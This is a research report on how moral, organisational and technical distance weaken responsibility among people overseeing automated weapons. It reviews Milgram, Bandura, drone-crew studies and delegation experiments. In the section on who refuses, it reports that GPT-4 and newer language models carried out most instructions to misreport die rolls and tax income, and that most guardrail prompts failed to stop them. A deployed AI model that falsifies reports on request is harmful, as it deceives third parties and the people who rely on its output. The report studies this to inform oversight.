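# Moral distance and non-technical oversight of automated weapons programmes

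## Moral distance, and who oversees a weapons programme

Moral distance is the separation between people who make a decision and the people it harms. It can weaken the decision-makers' sense of responsibility. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists use the idea to explain how ordinary people take part in killing that they would refuse to do with their own hands. Much of the discussion concerns soldiers and pilots. But a legislator who votes to fund an armed drone, or a minister who approves its use, is usually further from the people it kills than the crew who fly it, and often knows little about how its software works. Such a person is a non-technical overseer, meaning someone who has authority over a weapons programme but cannot independently assess how the system works.

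### Forms of distance

*Moral Distance in AI*, a definition from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, names physical, psychological and procedural separation. In a weapons programme the procedural kind covers two different problems, so this report divides it into organisational and technical distance. Physical distance is distance in space, as between a drone crew at a home airbase and a village overseas, and often in time as well, since a landmine can kill someone decades after a soldier buried it. Psychological distance is the failure to feel that the victim is a person like oneself, or that the killing is one's own act. Organisational distance arises when many people each do part of the work and nobody regards the whole as their own doing. Technical distance arises when the person who approves the weapon does not understand how it finds its target.

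These forms of distance often do not occur together. In the *Autonomous weapons mini-series*, a set of blog posts hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus gives the example of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which killers hacked their neighbours to death while calling them cockroaches. The killers were physically close to their victims but psychologically distant from them. A general who orders an attack and then watches it happen is in roughly the opposite position, because others carry out the attack but the general need not feel detached from it.

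Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, argues that moral distance is a problem of knowledge. He starts from Aristotle's two conditions for holding people responsible, that nobody forced them and that they knew what they were doing. In a hand-to-hand fight, each fighter sees a face and a body as vulnerable as his own. A bomber crew or a drone pilot knows much less about what the weapon does to the people below, and so meets the second condition only in part. An official who buys a target-recognition system without knowing what it responds to arguably falls short of the same condition, but through ignorance of the means. Coeckelbergh qualifies his thesis by adding that long surveillance can let a pilot imagine the lives of the people on the screen. E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* quotes the researcher Peter Lee making a similar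 point about British crews, who were further from their targets than ever yet saw events on the ground in great detail.

Moral distance is not itself unlawful. As Leveringhaus points out in his ICRC post, whether an attack is legal under the law of armed conflict depends on whether it spares civilians as it should, not on how many people stand between the order and the explosion. A long chain of people becomes a problem after a crime, when each person in it may have contributed too little for a court to hold anyone responsible.

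### How people disengage

The fullest psychological account of weakened responsibility comes from Albert Bandura of Stanford University. In his theory, people keep to their moral standards mostly because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But this self-censure has to be activated, and people can prevent that through what he calls moral disengagement, the mental steps by which they do harm without blaming themselves. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight of these steps, which change how a person sees the conduct, their own part in it, its effects or the victims.

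Bandura's descriptions of the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement allow us to sort them by whether they need distance, though he did not do so himself. Most of the examples below come from Bandura's *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017) and Reichert's *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, a review of the research.

| Mechanism | Weapons example | Does it need distance? |
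|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | An official defends drone strikes as self-defence against an imminent attack | No |
| Euphemistic labelling | Drone staff call a successful strike a "jackpot" | No |
| Advantageous comparison | An advocate calls drones humane because other ways of fighting kill more civilians | No |
| Displacement of responsibility | A soldier fires on orders and leaves the moral burden with the commander | Yes, organisational: someone else must be there to take the blame |
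| Diffusion of responsibility | A foreman in a missile factory thinks about output and leaves the missile's use to others | Yes, organisational: the work must be divided |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Officials record dead bystanders as enemies unless someone later proves otherwise | Not strictly, but physical distance makes it much easier |
| Dehumanisation | A drone operator describes the target as a mobile phone | No |
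| Attribution of blame | A commander blames civilian deaths wholly on the fighters who hid nearby | No |

Five of the eight mechanisms therefore work face to face. In the My Lai massacre of 1968, one of Bandura's own cases, American soldiers killed some 500 Vietnamese villagers at close quarters. Hugh Thompson, who intervened, started further away than the killers. He arrived by helicopter, saw what was happening and put his aircraft in the line of fire. Seeing the victims mattered, but so did his readiness to see them as people.

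Two of Bandura's remarks apply to oversight. He holds that moral disengagement is easiest for the intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. He also observes that people at the top often avoid asking obvious questions so that nobody can tell them what they would rather not know. In the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal over secret arms sales, he cites an American secretary of state who told an adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." An overseer may therefore be ignorant of a weapon by choice as well as for lack of training.

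*Moral disengagement revisited* (Bandura, 2017) explains that the same mechanisms can engage people morally in a mission while disengaging them from the killing it requires. A legislator who votes for a weapon out of real concern for the country's soldiers may, for that reason, feel little need to ask who else it will kill.

The theory has some support outside the laboratory. Reichert gathered twelve articles, seven of them involving one researcher, Alfred McAlister, and found that people who score higher on moral disengagement also tend to support military force. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which cannot show whether moral disengagement causes that support, because people who already favour a war will readily find justifications for it. The surveys also measured opinion among the public and students, not the decisions of officials running a programme.

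### Grossman on range, Bauman on bureaucracy

Most writing on the subject draws on two older accounts. Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that nearly everyone has a strong inborn resistance to killing other people. He thought this resistance was strongest at close range and weakened with distance. His main historical evidence came from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian in the Second World War, who interviewed units fresh from combat and claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of soldiers fired their weapons. Marshall later put the share at 55 per cent in Korea and above 90 per cent in Vietnam, and Grossman credited the rise to new training methods.

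The figures are very doubtful. The military historian Robert Engen (2023; first printed about 2008) recounts that Marshall's surviving notebooks show no sign of the counting such a ratio would require, and that none of his assistants remembered him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Engen then went through more than 150 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in soon after combat in 1944 and 1945. No officer mentioned soldiers failing to fire. Their usual complaint was that the men fired too much and gave away their positions. The questionnaires cannot settle what American riflemen did, because they came from Canadian officers describing their own men. In a later article, *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Engen (2011) drew the narrower conclusion that it is premature to extend Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers he studied.

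A further difficulty, probably the larger one for the question of distance, is that Marshall's ratios compare riflemen in different wars rather than people killing at different ranges. Even sound figures would therefore leave Grossman's claim about range unproved, and that claim could be true even if the ratios are wrong. Engen, who rejects the inborn resistance to killing altogether, still calls Grossman's work on physical distance "extremely insightful".

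In *Modernity and the holocaust*, the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) argued that the Nazi genocide would have been unthinkable without modern bureaucracy. Hitler set the aim of removing the Jews. Officials then worked through a series of schemes, including forced emigration and deportation to Madagascar, and arrived at extermination through budgeting, judgements of feasibility and routine procedure. In such an organisation, obedience replaces conscience, and a clerk can feel honourable for having done the job well. Bauman held that nothing in bureaucracy's rules of efficiency prevents genocide, though bureaucracy does not inevitably lead to it.

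One detail of his argument closely fits weapons oversight, even if one doesn't accept the rest. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's picture of a "political master" who faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an "expert". The master decides what should be done, and the experts judge how to do it.

Bauman took his evidence from other scholars' histories, mainly Raul Hilberg's study of the German administration, and reinterpreted it. The sociologist Larry Ray considers the book hugely influential but notes that sociologists received it without much critical analysis, and that Bauman drew eclectically on existing critiques of modern society. Bandura cites the historian Daniel Goldhagen's finding that many perpetrators were more than willing, which raises a more basic doubt. If hatred motivated much of the killing, organisational distance explains less of it than Bauman supposed.

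### Two kinds of system

How far a person stands from the harm depends partly on what has been automated. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which requires autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Once activated, such a weapon can do both without further human action. A loitering munition that circles an area until its sensors match a target, then dives without human approval, meets this definition. A drone that a crew steers and fires by remote control is not autonomous, however advanced its electronics.

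A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. How much it differs, legally and morally, from a weapon that selects its own targets depends on what that person does in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. An officer who has a long list of proposed targets, little time and no means of examining the reasons behind each one may approve nearly all of them. The software has then in effect selected the targets, although the officer formally made the decision.

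### The chain of overseers

At least seven kinds of people usually stand between the vote that funds an automated weapon and the person it kills. Countries divide the work differently, but the pattern is similar.

Legislators see budget requests, testimony and summary reports, and perhaps a demonstration arranged by the manufacturer. They learn about victims from totals or from the press. A minister or appointed official gets fuller briefings and may have to approve the weapon or a class of strikes, but specialists have already chosen which options and figures to present. Casualties appear in those briefings mostly as estimates.

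The programme manager knows the contracts, the schedule and many of the known faults, but sees no victims and may have moved to another post before anyone fires the weapon. Testers know the system's behaviour best, at least under trial conditions. Their work includes operational testing, in which a weapon's intended users try it in realistic conditions before it is fielded. Testers see the weapon fail, but only against dummy targets. Government lawyers carry out the weapons legal review, which checks whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. They think about victims more explicitly than most people in the chain, though as legal categories, and they rely on engineers and testers to tell them how the weapon behaves.

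Commanders decide where and when to use the weapon. They may see video and damage assessments, but they seldom see the data on which the makers trained the software. The operator of a remotely piloted aircraft may watch the target for hours and see the aftermath, but an autonomous weapon may give its operator little to watch. Leveringhaus writes in his ICRC post that a drone operator sees the target and the result, while the person who programmes an autonomous weapon does not.

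Few people both understand the system well and see its victims, and the overseers with the most authority tend to do neither. Some of the victims may be on their own side. An army has the means and the motive to find out how friendly fire happened, meaning an attack on its own or allied forces, which military reports call fratricide, but there may be nobody in the chain to count the foreign civilians killed.

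Formal approval alone does not close these gaps. Bandura describes the targeting rules that the Obama administration declassified. Lawyers in the security agencies first judged whether strikes were lawful, and the CIA and the Defense Department then nominated suspects. The president had to approve a strike if the suspect was an American citizen or if senior security officials disagreed. The rules required near certainty that the suspect was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Bandura reports that leaked documents and former officials described looser practice, with lenient criteria for the watch list and uncertainty about who was under attack. An overseer who read only the rules would have learned very little about how officials applied them.

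### Results, and how they came about

Outcome evidence is information about what a system achieved, such as hits, kills, accuracy rates or an absence of accidents. Process evidence is information about how a result came about, including the design, the data, the test conditions and the checks people made.

Suppose a contractor shows a committee software that tells military trucks from civilian ones, and it sorts 96 out of 100 photographs correctly. That score is outcome evidence. Now suppose every military truck in the photographs stood on an army base and every civilian truck on an open road. This is process evidence, and it changes what the score means, because the software may have learned to recognise bases. On a battlefield, where army trucks use the roads and civilians drive past bases, it could fail badly. A committee member with no training in computing can understand this once somebody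 explains it, but knowing to ask about it is harder.

Outcome evidence is still essential, because only results can show that a carefully documented design fails in the field. But a result applies only to the version and conditions that produced it. Renic and Schwarz note that frequent updates make such systems harder to verify, so last year's results may apply to software that has since been replaced. Results also depend on who does the counting. If officials record dead bystanders as enemies, a low figure for civilian deaths partly reflects that classification. Good results can also make a poor decision look sound, an error known as outcome bias.

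### Two claims to test

The first claim is that people permit more harm the further they stand from it, in any of the four senses. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue the opposite. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argues that machines can be built without the anger and frustration that lead soldiers to do wrong, in which case some distance from the fight would protect civilians. Renic and Schwarz answer that cold, systematic killing also has a long history. In the Second Boer War, British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded while they cleared civilians from the land. Both sides could be right about different wars, which is a reason to look at particular cases. The claim would be weakened if distant decision-makers proved as careful as near ones under similar pressure, or if orders, hatred or haste loosened restraint regardless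 of distance.

The second claim is that overseers who see only results miss dangers that evidence about the process would have revealed. It can be true even if the first is false, since a minister who thinks constantly about the victims can still be misled by an accuracy figure. It would be false if the results overseers received already revealed the danger, or if technically trained reviewers with the full record also missed it.

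## Experiments on distance and delegated harm

Nobody can test in a real war whether distance weakens restraint, because no army will randomly assign officials to work near their victims or far from them. Psychologists can approximate this test in a laboratory, using fake electric shocks, insects or small sums of money. Their results vary considerably in strength, and the experiments that most closely resemble killing are not the best designed.

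### Milgram's four distances

In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was acting and the shocks were fake, but Milgram led the teachers to believe they were real. In the version he published first, the learner sat in another room, pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of the 40 teachers, or 65 per cent, continued to 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered as they did so.

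Milgram then brought the learner closer in three steps. Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, shows that 62.5 per cent of teachers obeyed fully when they could hear the learner's protests from the next room, and 40 per cent did when they were in the same room as the learner. In the closest version, teachers had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate. Miller (2014) reports that 70 per cent of them defied the experimenter, which means 30 per cent obeyed.

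In Milgram's experiments, hearing the learner's protests reduced the number of fully obedient teachers by only one in forty. Nearly all of the fall in obedience came once the learner was in the room, where he and the teacher could see each other. Milgram changed nearness and visibility together, so we cannot tell from his results which of them mattered. This gap is important for drone crews, who with a good camera can see people clearly from far away.

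Two of his other variations are closer to an official's position. When someone else gave the shocks and the teacher only helped with the procedure, 92.5 per cent of teachers continued to the end. Obedience was higher with this organisational distance than with a wall between teacher and learner. Scientific American reports that when two other supposed participants, both actors, refused to continue, fewer than 20 per cent of teachers obeyed fully. Their refusal seems to have reduced obedience more than touching the victim's hand did.

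The comparisons are less secure than they look. Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority* describes the work as a series of demonstrations rather than experiments, because Milgram did not assign people to the versions at random. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), adds that Milgram ran the versions at different times and used only men in the ones about distance. The lack of women probably matters least, since a separate version with female teachers also produced 65 per cent obedience. Random assignment matters more, because differences between the volunteers in each version could explain some of the gap between 65 and 30 per cent. Differences in how hard the experimenter pressed them could also explain some of it.

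According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, scholars who later searched Milgram's archives found that his participants had received less thorough debriefing and suffered more distress than he suggested. Those findings damage confidence in his reporting but don't directly change the obedience rates.

Grzyb and his colleagues studied the participant's distance from the person giving orders, rather than from the victim, and found more obedience when the authority was close. Ministry officials usually work far from the victims and close to their superiors, and these results would predict compliance on both counts.

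### Killing ladybirds by remote control

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, wanted to know whether drones make killing easier. He and his colleagues built a machine that convincingly appeared to grind up ladybirds delivered by a conveyor belt, but killed none of them. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that each of 317 students received ten insects in plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill them all. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while the rest worked from another room and saw and heard it over a video link.

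The students who operated the machine remotely killed more, but how far away they believed it was hardly mattered. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the researchers told some of them that the machine was in California and others that it was across the country in Virginia, and the two groups behaved much alike. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. If so, moving a drone crew that already works through a screen from a base near the fighting to another continent should change its behaviour little.

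Members of the same team repeated the experiment with 205 students, after excluding ten who had not believed in the machine. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, report that remote students killed an average of about 7.0 of the ten insects, while those beside the machine killed about 6.4. The difference was not statistically significant. The effect size was 0.18 in Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and the plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 0.46. The team had recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, but could easily have missed a real effect half that size.

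The students' feelings differed more clearly. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, the remote group averaged 5.1 and the near group 5.9, an effect size of 0.42. The original experiment, by contrast, had found a reliable difference in killing but not in emotion. Katz and colleagues note that both effects ran in the same direction both times, and propose that remoteness dulls the unpleasant feeling, which lets people kill more. Their data fit that account, but the students rated their emotions only after they had finished, and having killed more ladybirds might well have led them to report less negative emotion. Katz and colleagues accept that the order of events is unclear.

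A screen probably makes killing feel somewhat less bad, but its effect on how much people kill is small and uncertain. The emotional effect may not carry over to human targets, since *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) cites research on drone operators in which physical distance did not reliably protect them from the moral weight of what they did.

### Asking a machine to cheat

An official who oversees a weapons programme tells other people, and increasingly software, what to achieve, rather than pressing a switch themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of distance, most of them using a simple test of honesty called the die-roll task.

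Participants watch a die roll and report the number, earning one US cent per point reported, so they can earn more by lying. In these experiments everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60. Lying could gain a participant at most 25 cents, but other researchers have found that behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

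Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the die rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them. The rates below combine results from this experiment and a second one, and the lowest range comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| How the participant reported | What cheating required | Share who were honest |
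|---|---|---|
| In person | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | Setting a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" | About 75% |
| Through training data | Choosing example data in which the reports were higher than the rolls | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

A short program converted the dial setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then altered randomly chosen reports until all ten added up to the target. The participant did not choose the false numbers or see a rule that produced them.

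Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call the moral cost of cheating. Most people want to think of themselves as honest and want others to think so too. Anyone who writes "if 1, report 6" can hardly describe it as anything but a lie, whereas "maximize profit" sounds like ordinary business. In this task the machine could raise profit only by misreporting. People could easily have worked this out, but the dial didn't require them to think about it. They could get the money without asking for a lie, and say afterwards that they had not known what the machine would do. In Bandura's terms, setting a goal lets people give the act a harmless-sounding label and leave another agent to carry it out.

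The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not confirm it directly. The researchers asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so any moral discomfort is inferred from how people behaved. The scoring was also strict. Any dial setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, though a participant who stopped one notch away may have felt honest enough. This probably explains some of the contrast, but not all of it. The main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats, and when they relabelled the dial so that one end read "not prioritize profit at all". Between a third and a half of those who cheated by dial turned it all the way to profit, which is hard to explain as confusion.

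The second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and they cheated at about the same rates as people who had no choice. Even with explicit rules, delegating lowered honesty by about 20 points in both experiments, which the researchers had not expected. People apparently relaxed their standards a little when they delegated the task, and much more when they could give vague instructions.

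Köbis and colleagues tested whether people behave worse towards machines than towards other people by having 390 participants write instructions in ordinary English, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and there was no reliable difference between the two kinds of agent. A further experiment replaced the die with a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans 85.0 per cent, a small but real difference. The strongest influence on cheating was how little the instructions required people to spell out.

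Research on delegation to human agents has found a similar effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people sharing out money tended to choose agents who would give the least away. The paper's own experiment, however, is evidence against a general rule, because people cooperated more when they delegated their choices in a game where a group must contribute or risk a shared loss. Delegation may do less damage when the people delegating could suffer from the result themselves, which is seldom true of officials who approve a weapon for use abroad.

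### Who refuses

The same experiments compared how human and machine agents responded to dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. According to their working paper, the human agents earned five cents for each report that matched what the instruction-writer wanted. They still carried out only 42 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax game, the figures were 26 per cent for humans and 61 per cent for GPT-4. Many of the human agents gave up money to avoid lying for someone else. They were not simply careless or stubborn, since both kinds of agent followed honest instructions almost without exception.

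The researchers then added short warnings, or guardrails, to the models' instructions to stop them from cheating. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest was a ban on misreporting rolls under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the standing instructions that a company gives its model or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. Three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, mostly kept cheating under five of them and stopped only when the ban came at the end of the request. The weaker warnings were more effective in the tax game, but only at the end of the request and not with Llama.

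All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The problem with the ban is likely to persist in newer models. The ban worked because someone had already specified the exact form of wrongdoing in writing. As Köbis and colleagues note, that is hard to do for every task, and a dishonest user has no reason to add such a ban.

One of their supplementary experiments resembles buying a weapon more than using one, because participants gave no instructions and only chose an agent after seeing the numbers it had reported in the past. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A buyer can similarly obtain bad conduct just by selecting the supplier with the best results.

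### Overseeing a drone with one option left

A decision-support system may leave the person in charge with little to do except agree. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants each watched ten short videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Near the end of each video the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failing battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always listed six actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available, or greyed out all but four, two or one.

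In the last round every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked people how responsible they were for it. Those with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than everybody else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. Felt responsibility therefore dropped when the last real alternative disappeared, rather than shrinking steadily as the options narrowed. Participants could technically reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, so this evidently did not feel like a choice.

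The people with one option were largely right to feel less responsible, because they had not chosen anything, so "moral disengagement" does not describe their response well. More surprisingly, those with more than one option felt more responsible for the crash, although no group could have prevented it. Felt responsibility followed the appearance of choice. Faas and colleagues therefore warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices". A second button that changes nothing could make an operator feel responsible, and appear responsible to an inquiry, for a decision the software had already made.

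The group with one option crashed the fewest drones in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the correct action available. The experiment therefore does not show that people who feel less responsible cause more harm. A real system would sometimes leave only the wrong action, and the experiment did not test what people do then. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same participants, reports that those with one option also found the work less meaningful, and that this gap widened over the ten rounds. People who find their job pointless are less likely to stay vigilant, but the sessions typically lasted 40 minutes, so it is unknown whether the gap would keep widening over months of shifts.

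### From the laboratory to the ministry

None of these participants ran a weapons programme, and there are serious objections to generalising from them to people who do. Only Milgram's teachers believed that they were gravely hurting a person, and his comparisons are the least controlled. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned their participants and found a large effect twice, but nobody was hurt in their experiments. An official who would misreport a die roll for 25 cents might behave quite differently when a decision could kill a family.

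Because the stakes are higher in a weapons programme, the die-roll task could either overstate or understate the effect there. Grave consequences make a bad instruction morally worse and usually bring more scrutiny, but they also increase the temptation to give one, since a minister may have a war to win and soldiers to protect. The wrong was also clearer in the die-roll task, where everyone knew that false reporting was dishonest. Most officials regard killing enemy fighters as legitimate and disagree about how much danger to civilians is acceptable. The nearest equivalent to setting the dial would be a minister asking for more targets each week and leaving the staff to work out how, even though the same minister would never sign an order accepting a stated number of civilian deaths.

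The participants' lack of expertise is less of a problem than it looks. Köbis and colleagues assumed that their participants would not know the programming methods and explained them with short animations, much as a legislator learns about target recognition. The lack of expertise is a greater weakness in the drone experiment, because military operators receive training, which might teach them to feel responsible for a recommendation they only approve.

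The most serious objection to applying these experiments to officials is that the participants who instructed machines did not work within an institution. They worked alone and online, with no lawyer to consult and no career at risk, whereas officials have to consider colleagues, records and sometimes courts. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could restrain an official who expects somebody to read it. But Milgram's variations suggest that an institution can either increase or reduce obedience. His participants were most obedient when another person gave the shock, and among the least obedient when their peers refused to continue. A review board might restrain officials if its members were willing to refuse, or it might only divide responsibility among more people.

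The finding about goals holds up best against these objections, at least in its general form. It depends only on people caring how they appear to themselves and others, and officials surely do. It is reasonable to expect that some officials will use a broad target to get results they would not request in writing, although nobody should expect honesty to fall by 80 points in a defence ministry. It is therefore reasonable to ask officials to state in advance how much civilian harm they will accept.

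The loss of refusal also carries over to autonomous weapons, more because of their design than because of psychology. A human subordinate can object to an order, as more than half of the human agents did when told to cheat fully in the die-roll task, but an autonomous weapon is restrained only where an engineer has foreseen the situation and built in a limit. The experiments cannot show how often soldiers would refuse in its place, and Milgram's figures are a reason not to assume that most would.

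The drone result is narrower, applying to operators who can either approve a recommendation or do nothing. It might extend to a minister whose staff bring a single option to sign. The evidence is weakest for the idea most people start with, that physical distance in itself makes people kill more. The best evidence for it is an experiment on killing insects, in which how far away participants believed the insects were made little difference. A repeat of the experiment found no reliable increase in killing.

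## What happens to drone crews who kill from afar

Armed drone crews kill people they watch on a screen, often from another continent. They are the closest real-world counterpart to the students who thought they were grinding up ladybirds over a video link. If physical distance weakens restraint, the effect should show in how readily these crews fire. But most researchers have studied how the work affects the crews' mental health, which gives only indirect evidence about restraint.

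### The argument that drones make killing easy

Coeckelbergh takes the argument from two writers on military robots, P. W. Singer and Noel Sharkey. Sharkey describes weapons, from thrown stones to guided missiles, as ways to overcome a fighter's fear of being killed and his resistance to killing. A drone crew has nothing to fear from the person it attacks. It should also have less resistance to overcome, since it cannot hear, smell or touch that person and drives home at the end of the shift. The euphemisms Bandura found in the drone community, such as "touchdown", also leave out the person who died.

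Coeckelbergh further argues that a crew may see a man as a target from the start, rather than first seeing a human being and then failing to sympathise because of the distance. Analysts, lawyers and officials may already have put him on a list before the crew finds him with its camera. If so, killing could come easily even to considerate people.

Critics expected killing from afar to affect how crews behave. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, cites Philip Alston, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who warned in 2010 of a "playstation mentality". The scholars Royakkers and van Est feared that crews might be "too relaxed, too unaffected by killing" and do things they would never do in person.

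Being out of danger could also make crews more careful. Marcus Schulzke, whom Enemark quotes, points out that drone operators never have to shoot in self-defence. Their commanders can therefore set stricter rules for them than for frightened soldiers, who may mistake a civilian for an attacker. Distance makes killing worse overall only if the harm from the crew's reduced sympathy outweighs the benefit of their being calmer.

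### What the crews see

An American or British crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft and releases the missile, and a sensor operator, who runs the camera and keeps a laser on the target while the missile falls. They work with an intelligence coordinator and spend most of their time watching.

Coeckelbergh thinks this watching can undo part of the distance. People who observe a stranger for days make up a story about his life that brings out what he has in common with them, such as a job, a family and a bedtime. An American colonel who flew drones told the *New York Times*, "I see mothers with children, I see fathers with children." Coeckelbergh calls this effect "empathic bridging". He relied on press interviews and asked for proper fieldwork to follow. He also concedes that this sympathy does not seem to stop operators from killing, and that to this extent the original argument stands.

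Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth did fieldwork with the Royal Air Force squadrons that fly the Reaper, a large armed drone. Between July 2016 and February 2018 he interviewed 66 current and former members and 24 spouses and partners. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee argues that physical and psychological distance grew together for most of the history of air warfare. In 1918 a British fighter pilot shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Bombers in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet, and by 2003 the RAF had a cruise missile that it could launch from more than 500 kilometres away. The Reaper's crew is even further away, but Lee writes that with the camera at full resolution, its view is not much different from the fighter pilot's at 100 yards.

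The crew also sees things the fighter pilot never did. One Reaper pilot described watching a man for weeks. The crew learned when he ate and when he drove to the mosque, and saw him playing with his children. After a strike the aircraft stays overhead, and the crew watches the dead man's wife and children as someone brings them the body. A conventional aircraft often lacks the fuel to stay that long.

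Drone crews go home between shifts. A sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo helped on a three-day school trip and, 18 hours after getting back, was at work watching a prisoner's beheading he could not stop. Lee also sat behind a sensor operator as a missile flew for half a minute towards a man on a motorbike. The operator held his breath throughout, then said his heart was "beating out of" his chest. Almost all the crew members Lee interviewed described similar surges of adrenaline, though for some they lessened with time.

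Dave Blair, who flew gunships and then drones for the US Air Force, and Karen House, who counselled drone crews, explain this closeness in *Avengers in Wrath* (2017). They argue that it depends on "cognitive" distance, which is determined by how clearly the crew sees the target and how long it watches. A drone crew sees its target clearly and watches it for a long time, so it may feel closer to its victim than many soldiers who are physically nearer, such as an artillery gunner firing at a map square.

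The interviews are good evidence that crews don't generally think they are playing a game, but weaker evidence of how many crew members feel any particular way. Lee needed permission from the RAF to do his research and published the article in its own journal, while Blair and House were describing their own community.

### Post-traumatic stress

Studies have found fairly low but real rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among drone crews, which suggests that screens do not numb them completely. People with PTSD relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge.

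The best-known survey is *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014). It drew on questionnaire answers from 1,084 members of Predator and Reaper crews based in the United States. Forty-seven, or 4.3 per cent, reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The researchers compare this with rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment and under 1 per cent for drone operators in the Air Force's medical records.

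Long hours may explain part of the 4.3 per cent. People who worked 51 hours a week or more were over twice as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked fewer, and so were people with more than two years in the post. Long hours mean more exposure to violence, but also less sleep. About a third of the operators who did not meet the criteria still had trouble sleeping, which changing shifts could cause even without exposure to violence. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle and McDonald, 2014) reports that Air Force drone operators named staffing, shift work and long hours as their worst sources of stress, ahead of killing.

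The true rate could be higher or lower, because only 49 per cent of those invited replied and Chappelle and colleagues could not tell whether they were typical. Commanders had sent the invitations, so some operators may have doubted the promise of anonymity and played down their symptoms. Others may have replied because they were struggling. The medical records are more strongly biased towards under-reporting, since an Air Force pilot who receives a psychiatric diagnosis loses flying status until granted a waiver.

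Comparisons with the pilots of crewed aircraft give conflicting results. Enemark cites a study of medical records from 2003 to 2011 that found psychological problems at about the same rate in drone operators as in pilots who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Army Times (2026) quotes a 2023 literature review that found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in those of crewed aircraft. The results may differ partly because the studies count different crew members. In Air Force medical records from late 2003 to mid-2019, drone pilots had mental and behavioural diagnoses at less than half the rate of other Air Force personnel, after adjustment for age and similar factors. Pilots of crewed aircraft had an even lower rate. But drone crew members who were not pilots, including the sensor operators who keep the camera on the target, had a PTSD rate 32 per cent above that of other Air Force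 personnel.

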